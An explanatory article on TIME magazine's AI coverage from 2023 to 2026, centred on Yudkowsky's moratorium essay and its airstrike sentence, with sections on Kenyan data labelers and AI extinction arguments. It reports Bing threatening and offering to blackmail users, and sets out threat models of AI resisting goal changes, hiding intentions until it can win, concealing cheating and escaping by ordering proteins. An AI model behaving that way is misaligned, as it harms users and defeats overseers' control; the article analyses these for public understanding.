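# TIME magazine on artificial intelligence: the Yudkowsky essay, the covers and the TIME100 AI lists

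## TIME and its AI coverage before the essay

TIME is an American news magazine, a century old in 2023, known for its red cover border and its lists of people. On March 29, 2023, it published an opinion essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence for about two decades. Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop the training of the largest AI models worldwide and indefinitely. A reporter soon raised the essay in the White House briefing room. Over the next three and a half years, TIME repeatedly put AI on its cover, built a group of AI reporters and began a yearly list of the 100 people it judged most influential in the field.

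By the time TIME published the essay, its reporters had been investigating AI companies since the start of the year, and the magazine had already printed a warning that the technology might escape human control.

### The magazine

Henry Luce co-founded TIME in 1923. Its present owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, bought it in 2018 for $190 million, less than a year after the Meredith Corporation had acquired it with the rest of Time Inc., as Columbia Journalism Review reported. Marc Benioff co-founded the software company Salesforce, which has investments in AI companies.

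TIME changed editors the same week it published Yudkowsky's essay. On Monday, March 27, 2023, chief executive Jessica Sibley told staff that Edward Felsenthal, editor in chief since 2017, was stepping down. Her note, published in TIME as *Sam Jacobs is Named Interim Editor in Chief*, gave the job to Jacobs, Felsenthal's deputy, "beginning today". The June 1 date in Tobitt (2023), *Time editor-in-chief Edward Felsenthal steps down*, is when Felsenthal was to leave the staff and become a contributing editor. Jacobs got the post permanently on April 24, according to Maher (2023), *Time appoints deputy editor Sam Jacobs as new editor-in-chief*. The essay therefore came out on Jacobs's third day in charge, and all of TIME's AI coverage from the preceding winter ran under Felsenthal. In her note, Sibley credited Felsenthal with taking the magazine into business, health and climate, but did not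 mention AI.

When Jacobs's appointment became permanent, TIME had a worldwide audience of 105 million people by its own count, 45% of them under 35. That reach helps explain why a TIME cover matters to people who never buy the magazine. The cover singles out one subject from the week's news and attaches the name of an old, familiar institution to it, and TIME's lists do the same for people. The best known list, the TIME100 of the world's most influential people, has appeared every year since 2004. Sibley counted the summit and awards that have grown up around it among the company's main achievements.

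An opinion essay carries less of that authority, at least formally. A staff reporter gathers evidence, puts the findings to the people concerned and prints their answers, while an outside contributor argues a case in his or her own name. TIME publishes commentary in a section called Ideas, where it tells readers that the opinions "do not necessarily reflect the views of TIME editors." Yudkowsky's essay belongs to that section, and TIME's *Site Map » Ideas* lists it a few lines from columns on prison conditions, the Turkish president and giant blobs of seaweed. Running the essay committed the editors only to the judgment that its argument deserved readers.

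### Some terms

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on neural networks, programs made of many small, linked calculations. In *The A to Z of Artificial Intelligence*, a glossary TIME published in April 2023, its London reporter Billy Perrigo explained how these networks learn. Engineers feed a network large amounts of data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the calculations so that the outputs resemble patterns in that data. According to Perrigo, more computing power allows for a bigger network, which can pick up more abstract patterns, and gives the adjustments more time to approach their best values.

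A large training run is this process at full scale. It is a long computation on thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that produces a leading AI model. A GPU cluster is a large group of GPUs, usually in a data center. Clusters are expensive and hard to hide, so people who want to slow AI down tend to focus their proposals on chips and training runs, which would be much easier to control than what researchers know or write.

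Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. Superhuman AI, which nobody had built in 2023, would be far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. Someone who expects superhuman AI to arrive before anyone has solved alignment has a reason to worry about extinction, while someone who doubts that it will arrive, or that alignment will still be unsolved when it does, has much less reason. In *Breaking down the jargon of AI*, a newsletter from around April 2023, Perrigo described the risk of AI wiping out humanity as an idea from a fringe group that was "beginning to catch on."

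### After ChatGPT

AI was a minor subject in TIME's opinion pages in the autumn of 2022. TIME's *Site Map » Ideas* lists roughly one hundred headlines from October and November, two of which mention AI. One column was about harm to children, and the other complained that people were not using AI to its fullest human potential.

OpenAI, a San Francisco company that hoped to build superintelligent machines, released ChatGPT at the end of November. It had more than a million users within a week. TIME soon ran an interview with the chatbot under a headline about its limits.

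In January 2023 TIME published Perrigo's profile of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Hassabis thought AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage human civilization, and he urged competitors to be more careful. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he told Perrigo, reversing an old Facebook motto.

Perrigo compared Hassabis's warning with DeepMind's own conduct. In early 2022 DeepMind had published its Chinchilla research, which showed that many leading models had been trained inefficiently and how to get more capability from the same computing power. Its internal ethics board discussed whether publication would help less scrupulous firms build stronger systems without safeguards. DeepMind published anyway, partly because, Hassabis said, "we weren't the only people to know". It was also considering a limited release of its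 own chatbot, Sparrow, in 2023. Perrigo concluded that DeepMind was not immune from competitive pressure. Chinchilla is good evidence for that, because DeepMind helped to speed up a race its leader feared, for a reason that any of its rivals could have given.

### The Kenyan data labelers

On January 18, less than a week after the Hassabis profile, Perrigo reported on the labelling work behind ChatGPT. GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, had learned from hundreds of billions of words from the internet, and it was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. That was too much text to clean by hand, so OpenAI built a second AI system to detect such material, using a method that social media companies already relied on. If people label enough examples of hate speech, violence and sexual abuse, a program can learn to recognise others. The detector could catch ChatGPT's worst outputs before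 users saw them and help remove toxic text from the training data of later models.

Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to be read by workers at Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with an office in Nairobi. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail. Perrigo (2023) based *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* on hundreds of pages of internal documents from the two companies, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the workers, who spoke anonymously for fear of losing their livelihoods.

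OpenAI had signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total, and about three dozen people did the labeling. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, of which the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2. Most were junior labelers, who earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings (about $170) a month and a bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit. Three of the four workers Perrigo interviewed said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and a passage could be well over 1,000 words long. All four described lasting mental scars and said the counseling sessions were rare and unhelpful. One, who called the job "torture", had recurring visions after reading an account of bestiality committed in front of a child.

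Sama disputed much of this. Its spokesperson said the quota was 70 passages and take-home pay was between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, but did not say which jobs paid the higher figure. The spokesperson also said that the $12.50 had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors, and that workers could see licensed therapists individually at any time. The main finding still holds, since the lowest wage Sama gave was below the $1.52 minimum that Perrigo reported for a receptionist in Nairobi, though Sama's figure is after tax and Perrigo's may not be. The evidence of psychological damage is more limited because it comes from four of about three dozen people, but their accounts agree and are unsurprising given what they were reading.

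OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had contributed to the detector, which went into ChatGPT. It called filtering harmful material a necessary step in making its systems safer. The company said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that their exposure to explicit content would be limited.

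In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI, collecting violent and sexual images, and delivered a sample of 1,400 for $787.50. A billing document classed some of them as "C4", OpenAI's label for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said that it had never wanted such images, blamed a miscommunication and said that it had not opened the files. Sama said that OpenAI had sent instructions mentioning illegal categories only after work began, and that Sama then cancelled all its OpenAI contracts, eight months early. Managers gave the workers another reason, Perrigo's investigation of the content moderators Sama employed for Facebook, which TIME had published on February 14. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive wrote to senior colleagues that "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." Both motives may have played a part. Most of the labelers were moved to other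 work without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One worker recalled the labelers' response when managers spoke of protecting them from dangerous content: "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families."

Columbia Journalism Review later credited the OpenAI story with energizing debate about the industry's labor practices, and the earlier Facebook story with a lawsuit in Kenya and a successful union vote. TIME's *Artificial Intelligence* page carried news of that vote on May 1, 2023, when more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT gathered in Nairobi to found a union. These stories covered harm that had already happened, to people a reporter could interview. The harm was also a by-product of safety work, so the reporting is hard to place for anyone who divides AI coverage into present harms and safety.

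### The arms race on the cover

By February, TIME was giving the business story more prominent coverage. In *Keeping AI in Check*, published in the February 13–20 issue, Simons (2023) interviewed Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who supported regulation. Simons also noted Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI and the "code red" that ChatGPT had prompted at Google, which feared for its search business.

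Felsenthal then asked two reporters, Andrew R. Chow and Perrigo, for a cover story on why AI had come to public attention, and gave them about a week. Chow had covered cryptocurrency, which had seen great enthusiasm and heavy losses, and Perrigo had covered social media platforms, whose owners had pursued growth first and dealt with the damage later. They wanted to know whether AI companies had learned from either industry, and whether the excitement would fade as it had before. Chow and Perrigo (2023), in *The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything*, answered that "this time is different" and that readers should be at least as concerned as they were excited. In print, the story's subtitle was a question about whether technology companies, now betting heavily on AI, were "making the same old mistakes".

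They argued that commercial competition was overtaking caution, and that month provided an example. Large companies had withheld their language models from the public while they worked on making them safer. After ChatGPT showed how much the public wanted such a product, waiting began to look commercially risky. In early February, Microsoft released a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology, and Google announced a rival called Bard. Within days Bing was threatening people. It told a German student, Marvin von Hagen, that he was "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", and it told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and ruin him.

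Von Hagen did not feel in danger, because Bing could do so little. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* focused on the risk from later systems. OpenAI's preferred alignment method was reinforcement learning with human feedback, which rewards a model for polite and helpful behavior and penalizes it for the opposite. Connor Leahy, the head of the London AI safety company Conjecture, thought this only put "a nice little mask" on a system whose workings remained alien. An unexpected prompt could knock the mask off. Leahy called Bing's alter ego "a warning shot" and expected systems of its type to become "existentially dangerous".

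Microsoft responded that Bing went astray mostly in long conversations and that public feedback was helping to make it safer. That supports releasing a product early, while its mistakes still do little harm, but the argument is weaker if products improve faster than anyone's understanding of them, which was Leahy's point. Some evidence also ran against the cover story, since DeepMind was holding Sparrow back so that it could learn to cite its sources. But delaying one chatbot did little to slow the industry, and Hassabis had already conceded that DeepMind might have to rethink its openness about research.

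### A warning about control

Leahy's fears were only part of a news story about a search engine. About ten days later, on February 27, TIME's Ideas section ran a full column on the subject, *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever* (Barten and Yampolskiy, 2023). It set out much of the argument that AI could cause human extinction, a month before Yudkowsky did. Otto Barten runs the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to inform the public about such risks, and Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville.

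They began with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which they meant an AI that can perform any cognitive task at human level. Since AI research is a cognitive task, an AGI could improve AI, the improved AI could improve it further, and they knew of no theoretical limit to this. They then argued that an AI pursuing one goal has a reason to resist anyone who tries to give it another, since the change would stop it from achieving the first. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more resources and more intelligence, so a capable enough system might seek both, whatever its makers had asked for. Researchers call this last idea instrumental convergence.

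As an example, they imagined an AI told to create a universal vaccine against a virus like the one that causes COVID-19. Because the virus mutates inside people, the AI might conclude that fewer people would mean fewer mutations, and that a vaccine that lowered fertility or raised mortality would make its task easier. They also cited a survey of 731 AI researchers, nearly half of whom saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely negative outcome" from human-level AI.

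The argument is weakest in its step about goals. Developers retrain their models constantly, and the models of early 2023 could not stop them. The argument requires a system that has stable aims of its own and is capable enough to defend them. Barten and Yampolskiy gave reasons to expect such a system but did not show that current methods would produce one. They also thought a technical solution would not be enough. Even if researchers learned to align AI with human values, somebody would still have to decide whose values, and Barten and Yampolskiy had little confidence in leaving that decision to technology companies, given the record of Facebook, Google and Twitter.

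Barten and Yampolskiy reached a frightening conclusion, but their requests at the end were mild and did not include a halt to training AI models. They believed about 100 people were then working on the problem, and they wanted companies to employ more. They also wanted experts to look urgently at ways to make the technology safe or regulate it internationally, and AI researchers and entrepreneurs to keep the public informed. They suggested that everyone else start by reading Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

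## Yudkowsky's March 2023 essay and the response to it

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not attend high school or college. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and in 2009 the community blog LessWrong, where he has written hundreds of articles on the dangers of AI. TIME put him on its first TIME100 AI list later in 2023 and called him one of the founders of alignment research. By then he believed the research had failed. On April 1, 2022, he announced that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. TIME said the announcement was not an April Fools' joke. MIRI does not match its employees' retirement savings, because it expects AI to disrupt the future too much for ordinary retirement planning to make sense.

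Since Yudkowsky no longer expected anyone to make superhuman AI safe, he set out to persuade people not to build it. He started in February 2023 on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency. He told TIME he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but the hosts listened, so he carried on.

### The pause letter

Yudkowsky wrote the essay in response to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, eventually more than 30,000, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute dates the letter March 22, but it became public about a week later, around the day TIME published the essay.

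The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause covering every major developer, and a government moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on making existing models more accurate and reliable could continue. The institute added in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that products already on the market could stay there.

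Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was better than nothing and said he respected the people who signed the letter calling for one. He did not sign because he thought it understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it". He estimated that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years.

Yudkowsky (2026) recalled in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that TIME gave him one day to write the essay so that it would still be topical. The day after it appeared, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had long assumed nobody would support a halt. Friends had then told him that people outside the technology industry, on first hearing about extinction risk from AI, tended to say that maybe nobody should build it. He still considered a treaty very unlikely, but it seemed foolish to him to "not even try to say what ought to be done".

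Patel asked whether this was crying wolf, and whether it would be wiser to wait for a visibly dangerous model. Yudkowsky agreed that existing models were not dangerous in this way, and thought even GPT-5 would probably not end the world. But he could not predict what the next model could do, and by the time it arrived, AI might be so widely used that a halt would be much harder to arrange.

### The argument

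Yudkowsky concludes that if anyone builds superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. His conclusion rests on four claims, some of which he argues for much more fully than others.

Yudkowsky's best-supported claim is that nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI care about people. Developers adjust enormous arrays of numbers that they cannot interpret rather than writing a model's goals, and OpenAI's declared plan was to have a future AI work out alignment. Patel objected that models learn from human writing and might therefore acquire something like human psychology. Yudkowsky compared the model to an actor. He argued that a system that can predict anyone on the internet has to be able to play all of those people but does not become any of them, and he expected its good behavior to break down as it became smarter. Patel answered that if nobody knows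 what happens inside these systems, Yudkowsky does not know either. That seems right. Such ignorance is a good reason for caution, but it cannot by itself justify the 99% chance of extinction that TIME reported as Yudkowsky's estimate.

Yudkowsky mostly asserts that an AI that does not care about people will kill them. Such an AI would not hate anyone, he writes, but "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". He compares humanity's chances to those of a ten-year-old playing chess against a leading chess program. He also suggests that an AI could get out of its computers by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. These points make it plausible that people would lose a conflict with an AI, but they do not explain why there would be one. Barten and Yampolskiy had tried to explain in TIME a month earlier why an AI with almost any goal might seek ever more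 resources, but Yudkowsky leaves that step out. When one reader sent the essay to four friends who did not work on AI, one of them struggled to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, and another complained of missing links in the argument, though both still favored precautions.

On the podcast Yudkowsky supplied some of what was missing. He said training would leave an AI with strange goals that were by-products of whatever it had rewarded, and if a very intelligent system pursued them, the world that best met them would rarely include people. The obvious objection is that an AI might have limited or mixed aims and leave people alone. Patel suggested an AI that kept humans around as a source of data. Yudkowsky thought any such story needed too many convenient details to be likely. That argument is stronger against any single story than against the chance that at least one of them comes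 true.

If he is right about this, humanity gets only one try, since nobody would survive to correct the mistake. In ordinary engineering, people learn from failures in weaker systems, as Microsoft did when Bing started threatening its users, and critics can reasonably ask why AI should be different. Yudkowsky answered in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that some safeguards would work on weaker systems but fail on much smarter ones, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would hide its intentions until it could win. He noted that recent models can usually tell when someone is testing them and sometimes conceal their cheating. This is better evidence than he gave in the 2023 essay, where he offered only his expectation. It doesn't settle whether developers would catch the problem while the systems were still weak enough to correct.

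His last claim is that AI companies cannot stop on their own. Many researchers privately expect a catastrophe, he writes, but keep working because others would continue without them. TIME's reporting that winter supports him, since DeepMind had defended publishing its Chinchilla research on much the same grounds. In 2026 he added that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut DeepMind down, Google would replace him. Governments are in the same position, because a country that stops has to worry about rivals that do not, unless it can detect cheating and respond to it. Yudkowsky accepted this, and his proposal follows from it.

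### The proposal

Yudkowsky wanted governments to halt all new large training runs, worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for themselves or their armed forces. Governments would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model. The limit would fall over the years to offset improvements in training methods. Under a fixed limit, he told Patel, models would still become more capable, only more slowly. Countries would have to reach agreements immediately to keep the work from moving abroad. If the United States went first, it would have to convince China that it was not seeking an advantage.

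Yudkowsky considered one exemption, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology, without text from the internet and never to the point where it could talk or plan. He would drop the exemption if it complicated matters even slightly. He did not explain in the essay why he wanted it, but on the podcast he said that he had little hope of anyone solving alignment within a few years, and that what hope he had was in making people more intelligent.

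Yudkowsky then argued that if intelligence agencies found that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wrote that diplomats should say openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange if that was necessary to stop large training runs.

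Both the demands and the tone of the essay were unusual. Yudkowsky quoted an email from his partner, whose daughter Nina had just lost her first tooth, and wrote about the grief of thinking that Nina would not grow up. After that, he said, he saw no point in "playing political chess about a six-month moratorium".

### In the White House briefing room

The next day, March 30, the subject came up near the end of a White House press briefing. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023) identified the questioner as Peter Doocy of Fox News. According to the White House transcript (2023), Doocy started with the pause letter and asked whether the government would regulate AI. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, released by the administration the previous October, and to "a comprehensive process" already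 underway.

Doocy then said that an expert from MIRI was warning that without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die." He asked Jean-Pierre whether she would agree that this "does not sound good." She and others in the room laughed, and she complimented him on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. She again referred to the blueprint and the process. Finally, Doocy asked whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, although the essay had said that the danger did not depend on consciousness.

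Neither of them named Yudkowsky or TIME, and nobody mentioned GPUs, treaties or airstrikes. The letter Jean-Pierre said the White House had seen was from the Future of Life Institute, though Asher's report attributed it to MIRI. She would probably have given much the same answers if TIME had not run the essay.

### The airstrike sentence

The online argument was mostly about enforcement. Many critics said Yudkowsky had called for violence, and some said he wanted to use nuclear weapons. He replied on Twitter on March 30 and 31, and later copies of the essay include the replies as addenda.

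Yudkowsky answered the charge of violence by saying that there is an important difference between lawful and unlawful force. He wrote that every law ultimately rests on force, and credited George Orwell and Robert Heinlein with teaching him to admit it. He thinks laws against building new housing are wrong, but he does not endorse shooting a city councilor who enforces them. This is a successful defense against the accusation that he was inciting private attacks, since the sentence in the essay is plainly about governments. It is a weaker defense to anyone who counts war as violence. One reader who liked his bluntness pointed out that lawful force, such as a police shooting, also kills people.

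Bombing a country that never signed the treaty is also hard to describe as law enforcement. Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that his plan was extraordinary in this respect. His precedent was Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. The airstrike shows that a state will sometimes bomb another country's facility to prevent a future danger. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the hardest case for the proposal is a nuclear-armed country.

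The claim that he proposed nuclear strikes is a misreading. He asked governments to accept the risk that the other side might retaliate with nuclear weapons, and he wrote that the taboo on using them first "continues to make sense to me". *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* gives the example of North Korea, which may have about 50 nuclear bombs, stealing chips and building an unmonitored data center. It argues that the United States and China should then tell North Korea to shut the site down or they will destroy it with conventional weapons. Yudkowsky thinks several wars, including the Second World War, began partly because one side misunderstood what the other would fight over, so he wanted such threats spelled out in advance.

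The plan is clear but still dangerous. Whether it is worth the risk depends almost entirely on how likely extinction is without it. Someone who, like Yudkowsky, is nearly certain of extinction can accept a small chance of nuclear war. One commenter who was frightened of AI, but put the chance of disaster below 20%, thought bombing Chinese data centers would kill everyone sooner and more surely than AI would.

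Other sympathizers worried mainly about how the essay would sound. A blogger who shared most of Yudkowsky's fears would have kept the treaty and cut the two most quoted sentences. Others expected to lose credibility with people in the industry who had been willing to listen. Yudkowsky later said that if he had left out enforcement, critics would have accused him of not realizing that a treaty needs it. The wider cause does not seem to have lost much credibility, since hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on extinction risk in May 2023. People still bring up the airstrike sentence, usually in a shorter form. Yudkowsky complains that opponents quote him as calling for "bombing datacenters", words he never used. The complaint is fair because the short version leaves out the treaty and the failed diplomacy that are supposed to come first.

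Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the plan. "I expect that we all die," he wrote on March 31. He added that he had spent twenty years trying to avoid a situation where the plan was the only option left. His remaining hope was that a coalition of nuclear powers might one day act without waiting for every other country to sign.

### Later versions

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that brought the argument to a mass audience. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (Currier, 2025) reposted the opening of a New York Times profile whose headline echoed the TIME essay's. The reporter called Yudkowsky "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher".

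MIRI has also drafted a treaty. As Yudkowsky summarizes it, countries would gather all the expensive specialized chips used to train and run large AI models into a limited number of data centers and use them only under international supervision. That is a little milder than the 2023 demand to shut the large clusters down, and it gives inspectors something definite to count. In the comments on a review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader predicted that the United States and China would both build secret clusters anyway. Another replied that it would be difficult to hide them from each other's intelligence services, and quoted the TIME essay's line about nuclear risk to show what a country would risk if caught.

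By then the idea of attacking data centers had also appeared in mainstream security writing. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that a state seeking AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and in the extreme case with strikes on data centers. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They did not want a worldwide halt, and the attacks they described would come from rivals protecting their own security rather than from allies enforcing a ban, as Yudkowsky proposed. Still, Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was discussing something similar to Yudkowsky's airstrikes as ordinary deterrence two years after the essay, which makes it harder to call the proposal unthinkable.

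The Future of Life Institute moved closer to Yudkowsky's position too. Its autumn 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 134,000 people have signed it.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the group PauseAI, he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, none containing an explicit call for violence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a blog in his name discussed the possibility of human extinction, but investigators were still examining it.

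Some of AI's supporters in the White House and Silicon Valley quickly blamed the people who warn about extinction. NonZero Newsletter reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, pointed to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Fortune that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize anxious young followers "even without explicit calls for violence". Dossier brought up the TIME essay in its commentary *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* and asked why anyone who really expected extinction would stop at writing op-eds.

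Yudkowsky answers that private violence would not work. If someone destroyed one company, its competitors would buy the chips and carry on, and if one researcher disappeared, somebody else would make a different advance a few months later. He argues that only a worldwide ban could help, and that attacks would frighten away the public and the politicians needed to pass it. This answers Dossier's claim that belief in extinction logically leads to violence, but it does not really answer Weiss-Blatt, because a frightened 20-year-old may not consider whether an attack would work.

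No reports in the days after the attack connected the suspect to the TIME essay. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that nearly all the prominent people who fear extinction had condemned violence for years. He also admitted that it would become harder to describe how bad the situation was without encouraging threats.

### What governments have adopted

The six months that the pause letter asked for ended in September 2023 without an agreed pause. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute asked the letter's signatories what should happen next.

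No government has adopted Yudkowsky's moratorium, his falling limit on computing power or his threat of airstrikes, and nobody tracks every GPU sold. A few existing rules do regulate computing power or chips, but for other purposes. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of computation have to assess and reduce the risks, but they may go on training. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, largely to keep its lead, whereas Yudkowsky wanted governments to give up that kind of national competition.

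He does think he may have influenced one bill. Its backers asked his opinion of a proposed national ban on new data centers that would last until there were sensible regulations. He told them that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a data center abroad. They later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules.

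## Covers and reporters from May 2023 to 2026

Two months after Yudkowsky's essay, TIME printed "The End of Humanity" on its cover, with the letters "a" and "i" glowing, and asked underneath how real the risk was. The issue was dated June 12, 2023, but its main essay went online on May 31, a day after the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement that put the danger of extinction from AI in the same class as nuclear war.

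### The "End of Humanity" issue

The one-sentence statement came from the Center for AI Safety, a California nonprofit. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. TIME's *AI Is as Risky as Pandemics and Nuclear War, Top CEOs Say* pointed out that the heads of the AI companies had not signed the pause letter in March. This time Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, signed. So did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. Nobody from Meta signed, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had already dismissed such warnings.

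The statement was easy to sign because it contained no specific proposals. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said a long list of them would have diluted the message.

Hendrycks also wrote TIME's cover essay. In it, he credited the statement to "a broad coalition of AI experts" and did not mention that his organization had released it, although TIME listed his job under his name.

Hendrycks (2023), in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, imagined a chief executive who gets an AI assistant to draft emails. It does this well, so the executive gives it the whole inbox, then access to bank accounts, then open-ended jobs such as designing the next product. Companies that hold back lose to their competitors. In the end the executive is in charge only in name, and AI runs the economy without having attacked anyone.

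Hendrycks thought natural selection would make this worse. The biologist Richard Lewontin had proposed that selection happens wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and spread faster if they are fitter. If AI systems meet those conditions, the ones that gain influence and make money will spread, even if they do so by cutting corners. They will also tend to be hard to turn off, because people will have built them into things like power grids.

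Hendrycks's argument fills a gap in Yudkowsky's essay by giving a reason AI might push people aside even if no single system acquires a strange goal. Unlike in nature, though, developers and customers choose which AI models to keep, and they could choose obedient ones, as breeders do with dogs. Hendrycks answers that competition takes this choice away. He gives the fair example of social media platforms, which kept the most addictive algorithms because those held users longest. His use of "selfish" is less convincing, because he applies it to any AI that takes over a person's job, with or without intent, and that definition would also cover a combine harvester. He asked for early regulation and public money for safety research, but not for a halt.

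In the issue's other essay, *How the World Must Respond to the AI Revolution*, TIME's foreign affairs columnist Ian Bremmer worried about disinformation, surveillance, job losses, and criminals using AI to write malware or make biological weapons. He suggested that people's growing dependence on artificial companions might matter most. Bremmer wanted a United Nations body modeled on the one that assesses climate science, and an arms control agreement between the United States and China in which each could check on the other. He admitted the agreement was far-fetched, but argued that if Washington and Moscow could make arms control work in the 1970s and 1980s, Washington and Beijing could do the same.

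TIME (2023) listed one more AI item in the issue's contents, a short interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued for carrying on. The issue had no essay by anyone who, like LeCun, thought the fear of extinction was misplaced. The cover question was how real the risk was, and the only essayist who dealt with extinction at length was the organizer of the statement.

Columbia Journalism Review's *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023) quoted one of the skeptics, University of Washington linguist Emily Bender, who accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, bias and energy use. TIME's news story on the statement reported a version of this criticism, along with Hendrycks's reply that societies can manage more than one risk at once.

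TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring ‘End of Humanity’ Slammed as Fake News* collected tweets that called the cover dangerous or the work of "doomers", though a few tweets are poor evidence of what the public thought. When the editors of the magazine Asterisk began planning an issue on AI in January, they expected to have to persuade outsiders to take the risk seriously. In *Why Worry?*, they counted a TIME cover story among the signs that the mood had changed.

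TIME also ran an online essay by Katja Grace, who had surveyed more than 550 AI researchers the summer before. Grace disputed the idea that everybody has to race because everybody else is racing. She wrote that somebody can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI. She compared the companies to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person thinks the ice might break, but bets that he can sprint more carefully than someone else in the crowd. Grace argued that everyone would do better to walk, and that real people, unlike those in a simple model of the race, can talk and make agreements.

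### Henshall's charts

Hendrycks and Grace both assumed that AI would keep improving quickly. In August, TIME reporter Will Henshall (2023) examined the evidence for that in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*. He traced progress to computing power, data and better algorithms, relying heavily on the research group Epoch and its director, Jaime Sevilla.

Training the Perceptron Mark I, a neural network from 1957 that could tell which side of a card had a mark on it, took about 700,000 operations. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 21 septillion, or 30 quintillion times as many. Chips had already been getting cheaper, but Sevilla said that around 2010 researchers also realized that bigger models kept performing better. Companies then started spending far more on each model, and Altman put the cost of training GPT-4 at over $100 million.

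Training data had also grown. The Perceptron learned from six examples, while Henshall wrote that LLaMA, a model Meta released in 2023, learned from about a billion. His figure for LLaMA seems to be roughly a thousand times too low, because Meta reported training it on more than a trillion tokens, or fragments of text. That would make the growth even larger than he described.

The finding about algorithms matters most for anyone who wants to regulate training. Epoch estimated that better methods had the same effect as doubling computing power every nine months, which compounds to a factor of 16 over three years. If a government had fixed a legal limit on the computing power used in training runs in 2023 and methods had kept improving at that rate, a developer obeying the limit in 2026 could have built a model that would have needed 16 times the limit in 2023. This is why Yudkowsky wanted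 the limit to fall over time.

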